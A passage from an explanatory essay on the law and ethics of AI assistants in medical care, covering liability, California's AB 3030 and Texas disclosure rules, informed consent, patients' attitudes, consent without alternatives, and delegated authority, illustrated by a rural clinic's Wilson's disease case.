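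Patients could also claim the full amount from the clinic or its insurer, which would then recover a share from the developer. If the woman took penicillamine for a disease she did not have and it damaged her kidneys, she would not have to wait while the clinic and developer argued over their shares. The clinic could owe more if it had skipped the copper test, and the developer could owe more if it had known that its assistant confused Wilson's disease with something else. A court would need the transcript, the model version and the doctor's edits to divide the cost fairly. Article 26 requires clinics to keep the system's logs for only six months, and a patient may not discover the injury until long after that.

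## California's disclosure law and the patient's consent

A patient who doesn't know that software helped choose her treatment has no reason to ask for its logs. Since 1 January 2025, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a law about messages to patients, has required clinics to tell patients about some uses of AI.

### Which messages need a notice

AB 3030 applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or sound, to write or speak to patients about their health. It does not apply to messages about appointments, bills and other office matters. The clinic must tell the patient that generative AI produced the message:

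| Kind of message | Where the notice goes |
|---|---|
| Letter or email | Prominently at the beginning |
| Online chat | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

The message must also explain how to reach a human, who can be a clinician, an employee or another "appropriate person". The clinic does not have to name the system, describe what it did or say how often it is wrong.

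AB 3030 covers only messages, so a doctor who reads the assistant's suggestion and then tells the woman about Wilson's disease in their own words does not have to mention AI. California's Medical Practice Act does not require this disclosure either, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). AB 3030 also does not cover a chatbot she uses at home unless a clinic or doctor's office provides it.

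### Ten seconds of review

The law doesn't require the notice or the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts the same 200-word message for two patients, telling each that she probably has Wilson's disease and should start penicillamine. The doctor opens the first draft for ten seconds and clicks "send", while the second goes out automatically. The clinic has to tell only the second patient that AI wrote her message.

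Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so the doctor had time for about 40 of the 200 words. The medical board might well decide that this did not count as reading. But AB 3030 sets no minimum time and does not define "reviewed", and the first patient is unlikely to complain because she does not know that AI was involved.

A slower review would not solve the problem if the doctor cannot judge the advice. In five minutes, the doctor could check the facts in the draft but still not know whether penicillamine is the right first treatment. The law requires the reviewer to have a licence, which could be a nurse's or a dentist's, but not to know anything about the disease. If 10% of such drafts were wrong and the reviewer corrected one in 20 of the wrong ones, 9.5% of the reviewed messages would still be wrong. Only the unreviewed messages would carry a warning, though the reviewed ones would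 be almost as likely to be wrong.

The notice was meant to let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024). By that standard, the exemption makes sense when review removes most of the reason for scepticism. Review may do this for invented symptoms, which g-AMIE's reviewers consistently corrected, but much less so for diagnoses, which their edits made worse more often than better.

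In April 2024, the committee proposed that AI-generated messages reviewed by a human should carry a label saying so. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) shows that the June version exempted these messages instead. Farouk and Soares (2024), in *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, then told the Senate that the state's hospital and medical associations were neutral on the bill. They wrote that patients want to know whether messages came from their providers or from AI, but a patient who gets a reviewed message under the exemption cannot tell.

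The April label was the better rule, though there are reasonable arguments for the exemption. A doctor who has properly checked a draft has adopted it, much as doctors adopt a standard letter. Patients may stop noticing a label that appears on everything, and the exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone review the drafts. But the easiest way to qualify is a quick click, which would not have removed the April label. Even under the April rule, "reviewed by a human" would overstate what the rural doctor can do.

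A newer law, AB 1979, may discourage ten-second reviews. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that from January 2027 clinics must take "reasonable steps" to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. A doctor with no time to think can hardly exercise independent judgement. But AB 1979 leaves AB 3030's exemption in place, so the patient may still not know that AI wrote the message.

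### The Texas rule

Texas has no such exemption. Under *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record must tell the patient. They must also review every record that AI creates, but this review does not excuse them from telling the patient. The rural doctor would therefore have to mention the assistant even when discussing Wilson's disease with the patient face to face.

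A second law, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), requires health care providers to tell patients that they are "interacting with" an AI system by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. The phrase "interacting with" fits the rural clinic badly, because the woman spoke only to a nurse and a doctor. Only the state's attorney general can sue under this law, and the provider first has 60 days to correct the violation.

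According to the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, S.B. 1188 does not specify how doctors should tell patients that they use AI, so a clinic might try to comply with one sentence on its registration form. A patient who signed that form in March may not connect it with a prescription for penicillamine in October. A notice under California's law at least comes with the advice it concerns.

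### Notice, consent and delegation

Both states require only notice, meaning the patient learns that AI is involved. Consent means she agrees to its use when she has a real alternative, such as having the doctor take her history without the assistant. Delegation means she authorises the assistant to do something for her, such as book a copper test. In the Boston study, patients could end the chat and still see a clinician, so their agreement was consent. Doctronic's users in Utah get a notice that they are dealing with AI, then delegate when they ask it to renew a prescription.

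The Hastings Center's *A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI* uses a fictional case to show how little a patient may understand about what she agrees to. A doctor examines a dark spot on Mrs Jones's neck with a new AI device. When she asks what it does, the doctor says it analyses pictures of skin and is "FDA-approved, don't worry". She agrees to a biopsy without knowing that the device's score heavily influenced the referral, or that its training data might not represent people with her skin type.

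A California bill, SB 903, would have required psychotherapy patients' informed consent before AI recorded, transcribed or screened them. Holland & Knight say a checkbox buried in the terms of use would not have been enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026, saying it was so broad that it would harm legitimate clinical tools.

### Must a doctor mention the AI?

Even without these new laws, doctors need a patient's informed consent to treatment. They must explain what the treatment involves, its important risks and the reasonable alternatives. To decide what else a patient must be told, about half of American states apply a professional test, based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose. The rest, including California, require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would find material, meaning important to the decision. British courts also consider what mattered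 to the particular patient, if the doctor knew or should have known it.

Under the professional test, doctors who don't mention AI are fairly safe from liability as long as most of their colleagues don't mention it either. The woman would have a better argument under the patient's test. But she would usually also have to show that a reasonable person would have refused penicillamine if the doctor had mentioned the AI, and that the drug harmed her.

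Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains its risks, but doesn't say that an AI system's analysis led to the recommendation. He concludes that American law would generally not hold the doctor liable for the omission. He sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks about AI, when the system is especially opaque, when it has an outsized role in the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs. Even these exceptions, he says, are "not certain". Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still find the law uncertain and suggest building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together.

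Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* cites another of Cohen's exceptions, in which the duty to disclose is likely to be strongest when the doctor "lacks a good epistemic warrant", or good grounds, to believe that the AI is right. This describes the rural clinic almost exactly.

Supporters of a general right to notice base their case on the patient's control over her own body. Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence is Used for Patient Care* (2024) relies on a 1914 opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that every adult of sound mind may decide what happens to their body. On this view, a patient cannot properly decide whether to follow advice if she is mistaken about where it came from.

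The usual objection to disclosure is that doctors do not list every tool they use. Patients do not expect to hear which textbook a doctor consulted or which program calculated a dose. They also cannot opt out of some AI, such as a sepsis alarm that monitors every patient in a hospital. If doctors had to disclose every tool, the few uses that matter could get lost in a long list.

This is a good objection to disclosing everything, but it does not justify hiding the assistant's role from the patient in the rural clinic. A doctor can usually judge whether a textbook's advice fits the patient. When they rely on someone else's judgement, they normally tell the patient, for example by saying that the liver specialist recommends penicillamine. They should be at least as open about an assistant whose advice they cannot assess.

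Cohen also asks whether a doctor must tell the patient about overruling the AI. If the rural doctor strikes out penicillamine, the woman may want to know that the assistant recommended it, especially if she could ask a specialist about it. She does not need to hear about every suggestion the doctor had good reason to reject.

### What patients say they want

In a national survey published in JAMA Network Open in December 2024, Jodyn Platt and colleagues asked American adults how much it mattered to them to be notified about AI in their care. About 63% gave the strongest possible answer, and about 5% said it did not matter at all.

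Disclosure seems to have only a small effect on how patients feel about a message. In 2025, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University reported an experiment in which more than 1,400 people rated replies to patients' questions. Participants slightly preferred replies drafted by AI to those written by clinicians, but were slightly less satisfied if they believed AI had written them. More than three-quarters were satisfied either way. This weakens the case for California's exemption for reviewed messages, since labelling them would reduce satisfaction only slightly. However, the participants were not waiting for news about their own health.

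People reacted more strongly to doctors who use AI in another 2025 experiment. Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for doctors. If the advertisement mentioned AI, participants rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment, even when the doctor used AI only for administration.

These results suggest that AI use can be material, since it affects which doctor people choose. But if patients rate a doctor lower for using AI to do paperwork, telling them only that the clinic uses AI does not help them recognise the risky uses. The woman with the tremor needs to know what the assistant contributed and how much of it her doctor could check.

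### What the woman would need to hear

Before asking her to decide about penicillamine, the doctor could say:

> "The clinic's AI assistant used the answers you gave the nurse and your old blood tests, and it put Wilson's disease first on its list. I've gone through those answers with you, and your age, tremor and liver tests do fit. But I can't check how it ranked the list, and I've never treated this disease. It also suggested a drug called penicillamine, which can damage your kidneys and bone marrow and sometimes makes a tremor worse. There are other drugs, and I don't know which is best for you. I'd like to test your copper and have your eyes examined before you take anything. You could also wait for the liver specialist, who takes about three weeks to reply. If you'd rather I stopped using the assistant, I'll carry on without it and still order the tests. The clinic sent your answers,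 without your name, to the company that runs the assistant. The company deletes them after 30 days and can't use them to train its software. If your speech gets worse or you think about harming yourself, ring this number at any time and a nurse will answer. I'm responsible for anything I prescribe, and the clinic is responsible for choosing the assistant. You can complain to either of us or to the medical board."

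This takes under two minutes to say. The data terms are invented, and a real clinic would have to get its own from its contract with the developer. Ideally, the nurse would explain the terms before typing anything, while the woman can still refuse. Different rules would apply if she had used a chatbot at home. Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* explains that AB 1979 will bring companies that offer health chatbots to consumers under the state's medical confidentiality law.

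AB 3030 would require at most two parts of this explanation, the mention of AI and the contact details, and only in an unreviewed message. The most important part is the doctor's admission that they do not know which drug is best. Doctors also have the most reason to leave this part out, because it may embarrass them and frighten the patient.

The admission does not make it safe to prescribe the drug. Similarly, Bioethics Today says that telling patients about automated hospital alerts does not lower the standard for using them accurately and reliably. If a careful doctor would wait for the copper test, the rural doctor should wait too, even if the woman says she is happy to take the risk.

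### When the alternative is no care

The doctor offered to continue without the assistant, but some clinics could not make that offer. If a clinic had only a nurse and an AI assistant, and the next clinic was a day's drive away, the woman could only accept the assistant or go home. It is debatable whether her consent would be freely given.

A lack of good options does not by itself make consent invalid. Someone with a burst appendix must choose between surgery and probable death, yet doctors and courts accept their consent. The illness has limited their choices, and the surgeon is offering a treatment. The rural clinic could likewise argue that the shortage of doctors has limited its patients' choices, and that the clinic is offering them a way to get care.

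The comparison is weaker when the provider created the limit. A hospital group that dismisses its doctors and then offers patients only AI is partly responsible for their lack of choice. The woman's position is the same in both cases, but the hospital group has less right to treat her agreement as approval of the arrangement.

A human alternative also takes up doctors' time. If four of a doctor's 40 daily patients refuse the assistant, each refusal might add ten minutes, for a total of 40 minutes, or about four other patients' appointments. The Hastings Center warns that opting out may become impossible as health services come to depend on AI. A clinic that cannot offer a full alternative can still let patients refuse parts of the arrangement. The woman might accept the assistant's help with her diagnosis but refuse to let the developer train on her data, or agree to a copper test but not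 to penicillamine.

Patients who have nowhere else to go also need protection from unfair terms, because they will sign almost anything. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to give up his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the form, partly because patients in his position had no real power to bargain. An AI clinic that is the only one in the area should likewise not be able to make treatment conditional on giving up legal claims or selling medical data.

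Regulators should therefore rely less on consent and more on minimum standards of testing and supervision where patients have less choice. The woman can decide whether a risk is worth taking for her own health, but she cannot inspect the software, and her signature does not show that anyone else has inspected it.

### Authority to act

An assistant that orders tests or renews prescriptions needs more specific permission than one that gives advice. "Manage my care" is too broad, because the woman could not foresee everything it covers. She might allow the assistant to book a copper test, send the result to the liver specialist and remind her of appointments for the next three months. It would have to ask again before it booked anything she had to pay for or sent her records to anyone else, and it could not start or change a drug.

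The patient's permission also does not make every action legal. The Medical Board of California says that only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state, and AB 1979 bars clinics from using AI to perform licensed clinical functions independently. So a Californian patient could not authorise her clinic's assistant to prescribe penicillamine by itself. Utah's pilots need both the patient's request and the state's waiver.

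The woman should be able to withdraw her permission at any time by telling any member of staff. The clinic would then have to cancel whatever the assistant had not yet finished, including orders waiting at a laboratory or pharmacy. But a patient who wants to keep her data out of training has to refuse beforehand, because the only foolproof way to remove data from a trained AI system is to retrain it from scratch, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

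Withdrawing consent can also be dangerous if nobody takes over the assistant's work. Suppose tests have confirmed that the woman has Wilson's disease, a specialist has prescribed penicillamine, and the assistant handles the renewals. If she withdraws her permission and the renewals stop, she may run out of the drug, and suddenly stopping treatment can cause liver failure. The clinic should pass the task to a named person before it switches the assistant off.

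Wilson's disease can also affect thinking and behaviour, so she might at some point be unable to decide for herself. Under English law, a person has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Capacity can vary between decisions, so she might be able to agree to a blood test but not to weigh the risks of penicillamine. Slurred speech alone does not mean she lacks capacity, though errors in the assistant's speech recognition could make her seem confused. A clinician should assess her capacity in person.

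If she cannot decide, the assistant should stop acting on her earlier permission until someone with legal authority has reviewed it. This representative may be a relative or someone she has formally appointed. The second Texas law already allows providers to give the AI notice to a patient's personal representative. The assistant could show the representative what the patient said about her treatment while she was well, but it should not decide for her. In an emergency, doctors can generally treat her without waiting for the representative, and should explain the AI's role afterwards.
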